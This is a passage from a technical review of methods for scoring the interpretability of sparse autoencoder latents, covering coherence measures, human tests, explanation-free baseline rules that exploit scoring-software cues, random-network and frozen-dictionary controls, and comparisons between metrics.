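Scoring with the small model is fast, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. The small model represents the passage as a whole and probably doesn't interpret the marks around the firing tokens. When Paulo and Belrose used the score to tell bands of activation strength apart, most AUROCs were close to 0.5. Only comparisons with the strongest band did better, at 0.64 to 0.70.

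### Coherence measured from the other latents

Scores that use embeddings also depend on the embedding model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine similarity between two images is 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINOv3, another vision model. An existing coherence score based on image similarity is therefore higher with CLIP, regardless of the quality of the latents.

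Their alternative, the *Tversky Monosemanticity Score*, uses only the SAE. Let Bᵢ be the set of latents that are active on image i, where active means above the latent's average activation in training. The score of latent k is

coherence(k) = average of |Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / |Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ|,

taken over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that both activate k. This is IoU applied to sets of latents. A latent for bird wings should score well because its images also tend to activate latents for beaks and feathers.

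One latent that responded to animals, textures, boats and food had a coherence of 0.05, and another that responded to islands and musical instruments had a coherence of 0.12. The embedding-based score was about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the first. Across latents, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for SAEs trained on DINOv3 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for those trained on CLIP.

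Filus and Pokuciński also trained a classifier on each SAE's latents and removed the latents that mattered most for a class. Accuracy on that class fell more for SAEs with higher average coherence. With one latent removed, the correlation between coherence and accuracy loss across the 18 CLIP SAEs was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the embedding-based score. For DINOv3, the embedding-based score had a slightly higher correlation.

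Sparsity may explain part of this result. Two images that activate latent k share at least that latent, so with K active latents per image the score is at least 1 / (2K − 1). That minimum is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. The difference matters because one of the SAEs with K = 32 averaged only 0.084. SAEs with small K also tended to lose more accuracy when few latents were removed.

The score can also penalise a latent for being general. Suppose that 10 latents are active on each image:

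- A latent for red things fires on tomatoes, fire engines and dresses. If two such images share no other latent, its coherence is 1/19, or 0.05.
- A latent with two unrelated meanings fires equally on birds and guitars. If two images of the same kind share six latents and two of different kinds share only this one, its coherence is about 0.24.

The latent with two meanings scores much higher. Redundancy also raises the coherence score. If the SAE had a second copy of the "red" latent that always fired with the first, two red images would share two latents and their coherence would double to 2/18, or 0.11. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the images' embeddings vary to guard against misleading co-activation.

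### Units for explaining a model

A dictionary of coherent latents may still be a poor basis for explaining a model, for example if many latents duplicate each other. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes that latents should together form a set of *atomic interpretable units*. This requires one concept per latent, one latent per concept, no missing concepts, no latents that never fire, and few active latents per input.

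They argue that averages over a dictionary should not treat all latents equally. If fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i on input x, its *dominance* is

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|,

its share of the total activation. They rank latents by average dominance, divide them into quarters and test each quarter separately.

Their test for one concept per latent, called DAME, does use an explanation, which a language model writes from the 20 strongest passages. A judge reads the explanation and ranks three other passages, one each of high, medium and low activation, by how strongly it expects them to activate the latent. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, so random guessing would average 1/6. In a synthetic check, they swapped high and medium activations in the explanations of 80 features. DAME scored the correct explanation higher than the swapped one for all 80, while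 yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22, because the swap doesn't change when a feature fires.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap is small and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it, but it remained after the researchers matched latents by firing rate and tried longer explanations. They also found it without using a language model as judge, on 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts. Their description of dominant latents as contributing most to the model's computation goes further than their measurement, because dominance is a share of the SAE's activation, not an effect on the output.

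Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one pair, the first latent fired on "the" and the second on possessive words such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their decoder directions still had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely, by similar amounts. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*.

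Both latents could do well on intruder detection, which examines one latent at a time and never looks at the decoder.

### Asking people to point and to name

An older test of whether people understand a vision feature showed them images that activate it strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images also activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 53% on one model and 60% on another, presumably by ruling out the new image that resembled the weak examples.

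In their own tests, participants see nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it fires, and a synthetic image made to activate it. The tests include no wrong answer for participants to rule out.

In the *pointing* test, they click where they expect the feature to fire on a new image. If p is the share of the image's pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and m is the corresponding share for the image's average activation, the score is

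0.5 · p / m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

Under the formula, the average score for random clicks depends on m, although Colin and colleagues state that it is 0.5 for every feature. When clicks are random, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m. For a feature confined to a small region, m might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35.

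In the *naming* test, participants describe the feature in their own words. CLIP converts the description and small crops around the activation peaks into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description and the crops. The chance score is about 0.19.

The table shows results from 377 participants on SAE features from six vision models, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. The first two models were trained on labelled images.

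| Model | Pointing | Naming | Participants' confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 80.0 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they pointed least accurately, so confidence is poor evidence of understanding. Models whose features fire in small regions scored higher on both tests. The flaw in the pointing formula can't explain this, because it lowers the scores of such features.

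The pointing test suits features that respond to something in a particular part of an image, unlike a feature for foggy scenes. Someone can also click correctly on a bird's head without knowing whether the feature responds to the beak or the eye. The naming test depends on CLIP, which may give the wrong result for a correct description of an unusual pattern. Because participants learn each feature from its strongest examples, neither test shows much about what makes it fire weakly.

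### Ratings from 1 to 5

The simplest method is to show a language model some examples on which the feature fires and ask how interpretable they look. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate 100 features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a scale of 1 to 5. Features from their own SAE, which chooses a layer of the model for each token, averaged above 4.4, while those from a TopK SAE averaged between about 3.7 and slightly over 4.0.

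The researchers showed GPT-4o only passages in which the activation exceeded 15, and dropped features with fewer than four such passages. They found that a higher threshold increased the ratings but left fewer features. A fixed threshold may also select a different share of firings in SAEs whose activations differ in scale, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge for one of their baselines. They call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

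For 100 features, human ratings mostly differed from GPT-4o's by less than two points, which is loose agreement on a five-point scale. A more basic weakness is that the rater never has to predict anything. It can identify a pattern that also fits thousands of passages on which the feature doesn't fire, and the procedure wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Three hard cases

*The examples share a topic, but the topic isn't the trigger.* Suppose a latent fires on dosages in medical text. All four firing passages are medical, and the intruder usually isn't, because Paulo and Belrose don't match intruders by topic. If 95% of intruders are about something else, a judge who notices only the topic scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96. Drawing intruders from medical passages in which the latent doesn't fire would lower this judge's score to chance, 0.20, while a judge who noticed the dosages could still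 succeed. The non-firing examples in the example-embedding score need to be matched by topic in the same way.

*The feature is coherent only when it fires strongly.* If the strongest tenth of firings is perfectly coherent and the rest look random, intruder detection gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28, while a rating based on the strongest passages could be 5. But intruder detection can miss a change of meaning between bands, because all four passages come from the same band. If the "buff" latent from section 5 fired strongly only on chemical buffers and weakly only on Buffy, every band would look coherent and the score could be nearly perfect. The version with intruders from other bands could detect the change.

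*A grammatical feature scores poorly on embedding-based measures of coherence.* The latent for possessive words can fire in passages about football, tax or cooking, so its firing examples are no more similar to each other than to other text. Its example-embedding score would be about 0.5. A coherence measure based on other latents would probably be low too, because the passages' different subjects activate different latents. In intruder detection, the judge can see that four passages have marks on words like "whose" and the fifth has them on random words, but without the marks it would probably have to guess.

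## Controls that a score must beat

A judge who guesses scores at chance level, such as 0.5 on a yes-or-no test. Procedures that contain no information about a feature can still score far above chance. To measure how far, a researcher can replace one part of the evaluation with something meaningless and score the result in the same way. The explanation is the easiest part to replace because that needs no new training, followed by the network and the SAE's dictionary.

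### Answering without the explanation

An *explanation-free rule* ignores the explanation and the text, and answers a test case using only how the case was built, such as the position of the marks. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that such rules do extremely well on fuzzing, the test in which a judge decides whether marked tokens fit an explanation.

Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random SAE latents from GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were the judges in all but one of the 1,001 runs. The rule "answer yes if the centre token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model judges averaged 0.838.

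The cue comes from two choices in the scoring software.

- *Where it cuts the passage.* It takes 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the strongest token is the ninth in 91.3% of firing passages. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the strongest activation, which nearly always includes the centre.
- *Where it puts the false marks.* It places the marks in non-firing passages at random, but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall on the same positions in each of a latent's non-firing passages, and almost never on the centre.

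The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is firing. The software marks an average of 3.6 tokens in non-firing passages and 1.9 in firing ones. A rule that labels a passage as firing whenever its number of marks differs from the number used for that latent's non-firing passages scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and inferred which version had produced them. A mistake about the seed would change the positions of the false marks. If these positions were truly random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the centre about 21% of the time, and the centre rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the judges on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is too close to half to show a difference. The result for the rule based on the number of marks is more reliable, because that rule doesn't depend on their positions.

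A general formula limits what any such rule can achieve. Take some property of how a test case was built, and let TV be the total variation distance between its distributions in firing and non-firing passages. A rule that uses only this property satisfies

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV).

For a yes-or-no property, TV is the difference between the shares of firing and non-firing passages that have it. If the centre is marked in 97% of firing passages and 1% of non-firing ones, the limit is ½ (1 + 0.96) = 0.98. If the shares are equal, the limit is 0.5. An evaluator can therefore calculate, before paying for a judge, how well the marks alone separate firing from non-firing passages.

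Other versions of the software have different cues. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma-2-2B use 127-token passages in which the strongest token can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. A rule based on the number of marks still has a balanced accuracy of 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges, though this result covers just 12 latents. EleutherAI's current software always marks the 25th token of a non-firing passage and rarely marks it in a firing one, so a rule based on that token scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that this software reuses a seed when it selects passages, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each latent. These rules don't apply to SAEBench, because it uses detection, which has no marks.

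If a judge's score is no higher than the score of such a rule, the level of the judge's score is not evidence that the explanation is right. The explanation may still be correct, and the judge may have ignored the cue.

### Correlation within and between passages

Simulation, in which a judge guesses the activation of every token, has a cue of its own. OpenAI's simulation tests for neurons in GPT-2 XL use top-and-random sampling (see section 2), so a judge can raise its correlation by guessing high values throughout the top passages and low values throughout the random ones, even if it has no idea which tokens matter. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

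r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

The first part measures agreement within passages. Its correlation, r_w, is computed between the real and guessed activations after subtracting each passage's average from the activations of its tokens. The second part measures agreement between passages, and its correlation, r_b, is computed between the real and guessed passage averages. η² is the share of variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the guessed activations.

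Suppose η = 0.3. A judge who gives every token the true average of its passage scores 0.30. A second judge, who gives every passage the same average but has a correlation of 0.3 within passages, scores 0.3 × √0.91 = 0.29. The scores are almost equal, even though only the second judge distinguishes between tokens in the same passage.

On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4's guesses had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting each passage's true average activation for all its tokens would have scored 0.288, the upper limit for predictions that are constant within a passage. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227. Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 used the cue.

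The split matters when comparing judges. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for fixed answer options instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences within them.

### Shuffled explanations

Researchers can test a rule that ignores the explanation to see how high a score is possible from the test data alone. They can also shuffle the explanations among features and run the test again to find out whether a judge uses the explanation.

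Chen tested Jev on passages without the position cue. Each of 49 features had five firing passages of 64 tokens, with the strongest token at a random position, and five random passages. Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Predicting the same position in every passage scored at most 0.015. Most of Jev's score, 0.285, came from differences within passages, so Jev was identifying particular tokens.

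Llama 3.1 8B also used the explanations, scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But it was not reliably better than a rule that picked the best position separately for each feature, which scored 0.171. This comparison favors the rule because it picked its positions using the real activations.

Random explanations also scored near chance in the tests by Paulo and colleagues (see section 5), so their judge was using the explanation. But this control can't rule out that a cue also raised the judge's score. Suppose a judge first checks whether a passage's topic fits the explanation and, if it does, accepts any passage with a marked centre. With shuffled explanations, the topic rarely fits, so the judge nearly always answers no and scores about 0.5. With real explanations, the position of the mark raises its score. An evaluation therefore needs both controls.

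### Whether the cues changed the results

A cue that raises every score by the same amount would not change the order of the features. Chen tested whether the position cue changes the order by comparing Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages with those on the 49 features' cleaned passages. The average score was 0.478 on the centred passages and 0.331 on the cleaned ones, though the two sets also differed in length and in the share of passages where the feature fired.

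The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The scores on centred passages had a lower rank correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a rule that always predicts the centre token. Chen had decided beforehand to call the cue harmful only if the second correlation was reliably higher than the first. The study therefore did not show that the cue reorders features. It could easily have missed a partial reordering, because in trials with artificial scores the test consistently detected harm only when position had a weight of at least 0.7.

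Some evidence also suggests that the fuzzing judges didn't rely on the centre token. In tests of 50 latents, three judges each saw 16 cases in which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. Each judge rejected all five non-firing passages with a marked centre and accepted nine or ten of the 11 firing passages with an unmarked centre. It is unclear whether the judges used the number of marks. They were more accurate on latents where a rule based on that number did well, but those latents may have been easier.

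Training a judge on such passages is riskier. Chen trained a small model to predict firing in Neuronpedia's centred passages. A version given no explanations reached 83% of the full version's score, and the full version lost 63% of its score on the cleaned passages.

Chen proposes four repairs:

1. Cut passages so that the strongest token can be anywhere, and include the marker for the beginning of a text when computing activations. Without the marker, recomputed activations had a correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 with it.
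2. Copy the marks in each non-firing passage from a random firing passage of the same length. No rule based on marks alone would then be expected to beat 0.5. Chen derived this result but didn't build such a test.
3. Report the within-passage part of simulation scores.
4. Report the best explanation-free rule alongside every judge's score.

### A network with random weights

A judge may use a correct explanation and still reveal nothing about what the network has learned. To check this, a researcher can run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did so with Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four variants:

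- *Random weights.* They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
- *Random weights with trained embeddings.* They did the same but kept the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output.
- *The network before training.* Pythia's developers had saved the initial weights.
- *Noise as input.* They kept the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the network couldn't tell one word from another. They expected explanations to fail here.

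They trained an SAE on each of several layers of every variant and sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged them. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise input were near chance. The patterns for detection and reconstruction were broadly similar.

Random networks did worse at the smaller sizes, such as 70 million parameters. That fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. Their results show that trained and random networks can have similar scores, but not that the scores are equal.

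The marks probably don't explain the high fuzzing scores. Heap and colleagues did use a version of the EleutherAI software in which Chen later found cues, but a judge that relied on those cues should also have done well on the noise input, where it was near chance. Detection, which has no marks, gave similar results.

### Why a random network has explainable latents

In two published examples, the latent responds to a token and seems to ignore its meaning. In one randomised network, a latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In another, which had not been trained, a latent fired on "trainers" whether the word meant shoes or medical training devices.

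An SAE can find such latents because even a random network gives each token a consistent starting vector. Heap and colleagues describe how later layers could preserve this information. Suppose a few active features z combine into an activation vector

x = Dz + noise,

where each column of D is a feature's direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that could recover the features from x may therefore also recover them from Wx. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but a small simulation suggested that these needn't destroy the pattern.

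Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network can also create sparse structure. They passed Gaussian noise, which has no hidden features, through a small random network, and an SAE could then reconstruct it with fewer active latents than before. They don't know which effect matters more in language models. But sparse structure alone can't explain the high explanation scores, because a judge can predict when a latent fires only if its firing is related to the text. In the control with noise inputs, which removed the consistent link between words and vectors, the scores fell to near chance.

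### A valid score for something the network did not learn

The explanation-free rules and the random-network control reveal different problems. If a rule based on the marks beats the judge, the score isn't valid evidence that the explanation is correct. The score can still be valid when a random network does as well as a trained one. For example, "the token 'Stark'" would correctly explain the latent above, and someone could use it to predict new firings. The feature is real, but it comes from the input text, not from anything the network learned.

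A latent that detects the word "Stark" is useful for finding that word even if it came from a random network. But a claim to have discovered how a network represents fictional characters needs evidence that a random network wouldn't provide.

A trained network has to represent tokens too, and it may well use a latent that a random network also has. Comparing averages also doesn't show which latents in a trained network are learned. Heap and colleagues found more complex latents in trained networks and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from those networks.

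### Measures that separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues got a clearer separation by measuring how many different tokens activate a latent. Let p_t be token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest passages. The *token entropy* is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, but in randomised networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

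Latents from the noise input also fired on many different tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. The trained network differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and high explanation scores, meaning they fired on a variety of words that one explanation could still cover.

Low entropy doesn't prove that a latent is simple. The "stop" feature from section 2 fires on only one word, so its entropy is zero, but whether it fires also depends on the word before. Hard negatives that contain the same token in a different context would test more directly whether a latent depends on context. A latent that responds only to the token should fire on them, while the "stop" feature should not.

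A measure that doesn't use explanations also separated the trained network from the random one. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly *leverage* is distributed across an SAE's directions. A vector has high leverage if the other vectors can't easily replace it. The study compared SAEs that EleutherAI had trained in the same way on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. The measure was close to its minimum for the random copy, between 1.004 and 1.007, and was higher for the trained network in all ten layers.

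This shows that SAE training doesn't always produce uneven leverage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* concludes that the excess reflects what the model represents, but trained and random networks also differ in simpler ways, such as how strongly their activations vary in different directions. The result comes from a single pair of networks. It also describes a whole dictionary, so it can't show whether any particular latent is meaningful.

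### Random dictionaries

The last control keeps the trained network and limits what the SAE can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder gives it a direction.

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.
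- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weight vectors stay random. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows averages over three training runs for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probes are classifiers on one or five latents, and RAVEL is the editing test from section 4.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe, k = 1 | Probe, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
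| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

To produce explanation scores, GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 latents from each SAE and judged each explanation on 50 passages where the latent fired and 50 random passages where it did not. The explanations averaged 0.90 accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures).

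Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted SAEs "match" fully trained ones in explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores come from different restricted versions, and none of the three versions does well on every measure. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does poorly on RAVEL. The explanation and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far behind on probes with five latents.

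Their significance tests also show more differences than the word "match" suggests. Across both models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probes with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The other comparisons don't show that the versions are equal, since there were only three runs of each SAE.

Some of the close results between fully trained and restricted SAEs on RAVEL mean very little. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the average of a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so the restricted ones had little room to score lower. On layer 12, where the fully trained SAE clearly beat 0.5, the SAE with a frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of its lead over 0.5.

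### How random the frozen dictionaries are

Explanation scores and probes depend on when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn which inputs best suit each direction, so the latents don't fire at random. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these scores. Explanation scores do distinguish the frozen-encoder SAE from the fully trained one. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

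The soft-frozen decoder can also learn directions that partly align with concepts. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a learned concept. By comparison, among 73,728 random directions, the number in this dictionary, the closest to a given concept would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept is practically zero, and conclude that the decoder's directions are very unlikely to align with concepts. Their calculation rules out close alignment, but partial alignment may be enough for the tests.

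Their experiments with stricter limits are consistent with this. The RAVEL score rose from 0.681 with a minimum similarity of 0.95 to 0.712 with 0.90 and 0.728 with 0.80. Fixed directions with the same kind of random start scored 0.562. Letting the decoder learn therefore seems to improve the RAVEL score, although a little freedom gives most of the gain. Probes with one latent show no such pattern, scoring 0.669 with fixed directions and between 0.637 and 0.659 with the soft limits.

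Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft limit because an ordinary SAE also seemed to learn without moving its directions far. After 5% of its training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. The researchers hypothesize that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from a large random dictionary. However, most of the SAE's directions may have moved further later in training.

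If a fully trained SAE can't beat one of these versions on some score, that score isn't evidence that learning the frozen part made the latents more meaningful. The latents may still respond to real concepts, because the network itself is trained and its activations contain those concepts. With tens of thousands of latents, some will also match a label by luck (see section 3).

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three versions alongside any new type of SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. The gap also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison with the frozen encoder matters most for claims about when latents fire, and the comparison with the fully frozen decoder matters most for claims about what the latents' directions do to the network's output.

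## Comparing scores from different scoring functions

A score that beats its controls may still be hard to compare with another score. Papers report AUROC, accuracy, F1 and correlation, which all have a maximum of 1, but a 0.7 in one can be a much better result than a 0.7 in another.

### Four meanings of 0.7

Under the definitions in section 2, an AUROC of 0.7 means that 70% of the pairs of passages are ordered correctly, and an accuracy of 0.7 means that 70% of the answers are right. An F1 of 0.7 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ignores correctly rejected passages. A correlation of 0.7 means that a straight-line fit to the judge's guesses accounts for 49% (0.7²) of the variance in the activations.

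Suppose a judge accepts 70% of firing passages and 30% of non-firing ones. The table shows its scores on two mixes of passages.

| Metric | Half the passages fire | One in 1,000 fires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.03 |

To get a correlation of 0.7 on the half-and-half test, the judge would have to accept 85% of the firing passages and only 15% of the others. Its other three scores would each be 0.85.

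### Adjusting for chance

Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since guessing scores 0.5 on some tests and 0 on others. A simple correction is

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect result. On the half-and-half test above, the accuracy and AUROC of 0.70 both become 0.40. The correlation is already 0.40 and stays there, because its chance level is 0.

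F1 is harder to rescale because the result depends on the choice of baseline. On this test, flipping a coin for each passage gives an F1 of 0.5, while accepting every passage gives 0.67. The judge's F1 of 0.70 therefore rescales to 0.40 with the first baseline and 0.10 with the second. The second baseline is the better choice because a judge can accept every passage without an explanation.

SAEBench's explanation test shows how much the correction can matter. As section 5 explained, a judge that always answers "None" scores 10/14, or 0.714, when four of the 14 passages fire. The average of 0.839 in Chanin's repeated runs then becomes

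(0.839 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714) = 0.44,

so the explanations delivered less than half of the possible gain. The right baseline varies between latents. If two of the ten random passages also fire, always answering "None" scores only 8/14, and the same 0.839 becomes 0.62.

Correcting for chance can also reverse the order of two scores. In intruder detection, where chance is 0.20, people averaged 0.65, which becomes 0.56 after correction. The median fuzzing score in section 5 was 0.76, which becomes 0.52 because chance is 0.50. The higher raw score therefore isn't always further above chance. These results come from different latents, so they don't show that one test is easier.

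Guessing is the weakest baseline an evaluator could choose. If a rule that uses only the position of the marks scores 0.979, as it does on the fuzzing tests in section 8, that score should replace "chance" in the formula. The formula then gives a negative result for the judges' average of 0.838.

### What the adjustment leaves unchanged

Two tests can have the same chance level and still differ in difficulty. In section 6, the explanation "the word stop" had an accuracy of 0.995 on a test with equal numbers of positives and random negatives, and 0.500 when the negatives were hard. Adjusting for chance, which is 0.5 on both tests, gives scores of 0.99 and 0, even though the feature and the explanation are the same.

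Base rates also remain a problem. The judge in the table has an adjusted AUROC of 0.40 on both mixes of passages. When the feature fires on half the passages, 70% of those the judge accepts are real firings. When it fires on one in 1,000, only about one in 430 of those accepted is.

Fuzzing and detection test different things (section 5), so even after adjustment, a fuzzing score of 0.5 does not mean the same as a detection score of 0.5.

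### How far the scorers agree

If two scorers rank the same features in nearly the same order, it matters less which one a paper used. Paulo and colleagues tested how closely scorers agree by scoring 800 explanations in five ways. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
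| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing scores, which both depend on particular tokens, agree well with each other. Embedding and surprisal scores, which depend more on the passage as a whole, also agree well with each other. Detection agrees fairly well with fuzzing and embedding scores, but much less with simulation. Ranking features by simulation and by surprisal would produce almost unrelated lists.

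Paulo and Belrose made a similar comparison on the 56 latents from their intruder test. Fuzzing correlated at 0.71 with detection, 0.69 with human intruder detection, and 0.46 with the example-embedding score. Detection correlated at only 0.50 with human intruder detection. The people in the intruder test never saw an explanation, so fuzzing scores contain some information about the latents themselves, not only about how well somebody described them.

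Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations directly. Raters read an explanation next to a passage and chose one of four options, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the token activations. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. The ratings' rank correlation with the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Because the top option refers to tokens, the scale may favour fuzzing and simulation.

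Neither sample is large. With 56 latents, the 95% interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.81 for a correlation of 0.69 and 0.27 to 0.67 for a correlation of 0.50. The intervals overlap, but both correlations involve the same latents and human scores, so a test designed for such pairs is more sensitive. By that test, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonably good evidence that fuzzing agrees better with the human intruder scores than detection does. The gap between 0.69 and 0.59 in the human ratings is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

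Shared parts of the pipeline can also make scorers agree. Fuzzing, detection and simulation all used the same explanations and the same judge, Llama 3.1 70B. A bad explanation lowers all three scores, and so does a topic that the judge handles badly. When Paulo and colleagues used a stronger judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for simulation on 100 of the features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, so the two scores still agreed when their judges differed. They didn't try different judges for fuzzing and detection in this comparison.

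In the intruder test, the four larger language models agreed more with each other (correlations of 0.85 to 0.91) than with the human judges (0.77 to 0.84). Some of this gap is noise, since the models judged 100 sets of passages per latent and the people only 10 to 20. But models may also share habits that people don't have, so agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than agreement between a model and a person. Agreement between people is hard to estimate from these data. On 40 latents with three to five sets each, two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude had 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other.

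### Measuring whether a score repeats

Before comparing two scores, a researcher should know whether either one would come out the same on a second attempt. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this. Score each feature several times, and divide the variance of the results into differences between features and differences between repeated scores of one feature:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance).

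If each feature gets the same score every time, the ICC is 1. If none of the variation comes from lasting differences between features, the ICC is about 0, and sampling error can make the estimate slightly negative. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

The ICC depends on how much the features' true scores vary as well as on how precise the test is. Suppose repeated scores of a feature have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the ICC falls to 0.26, although the test is just as precise.

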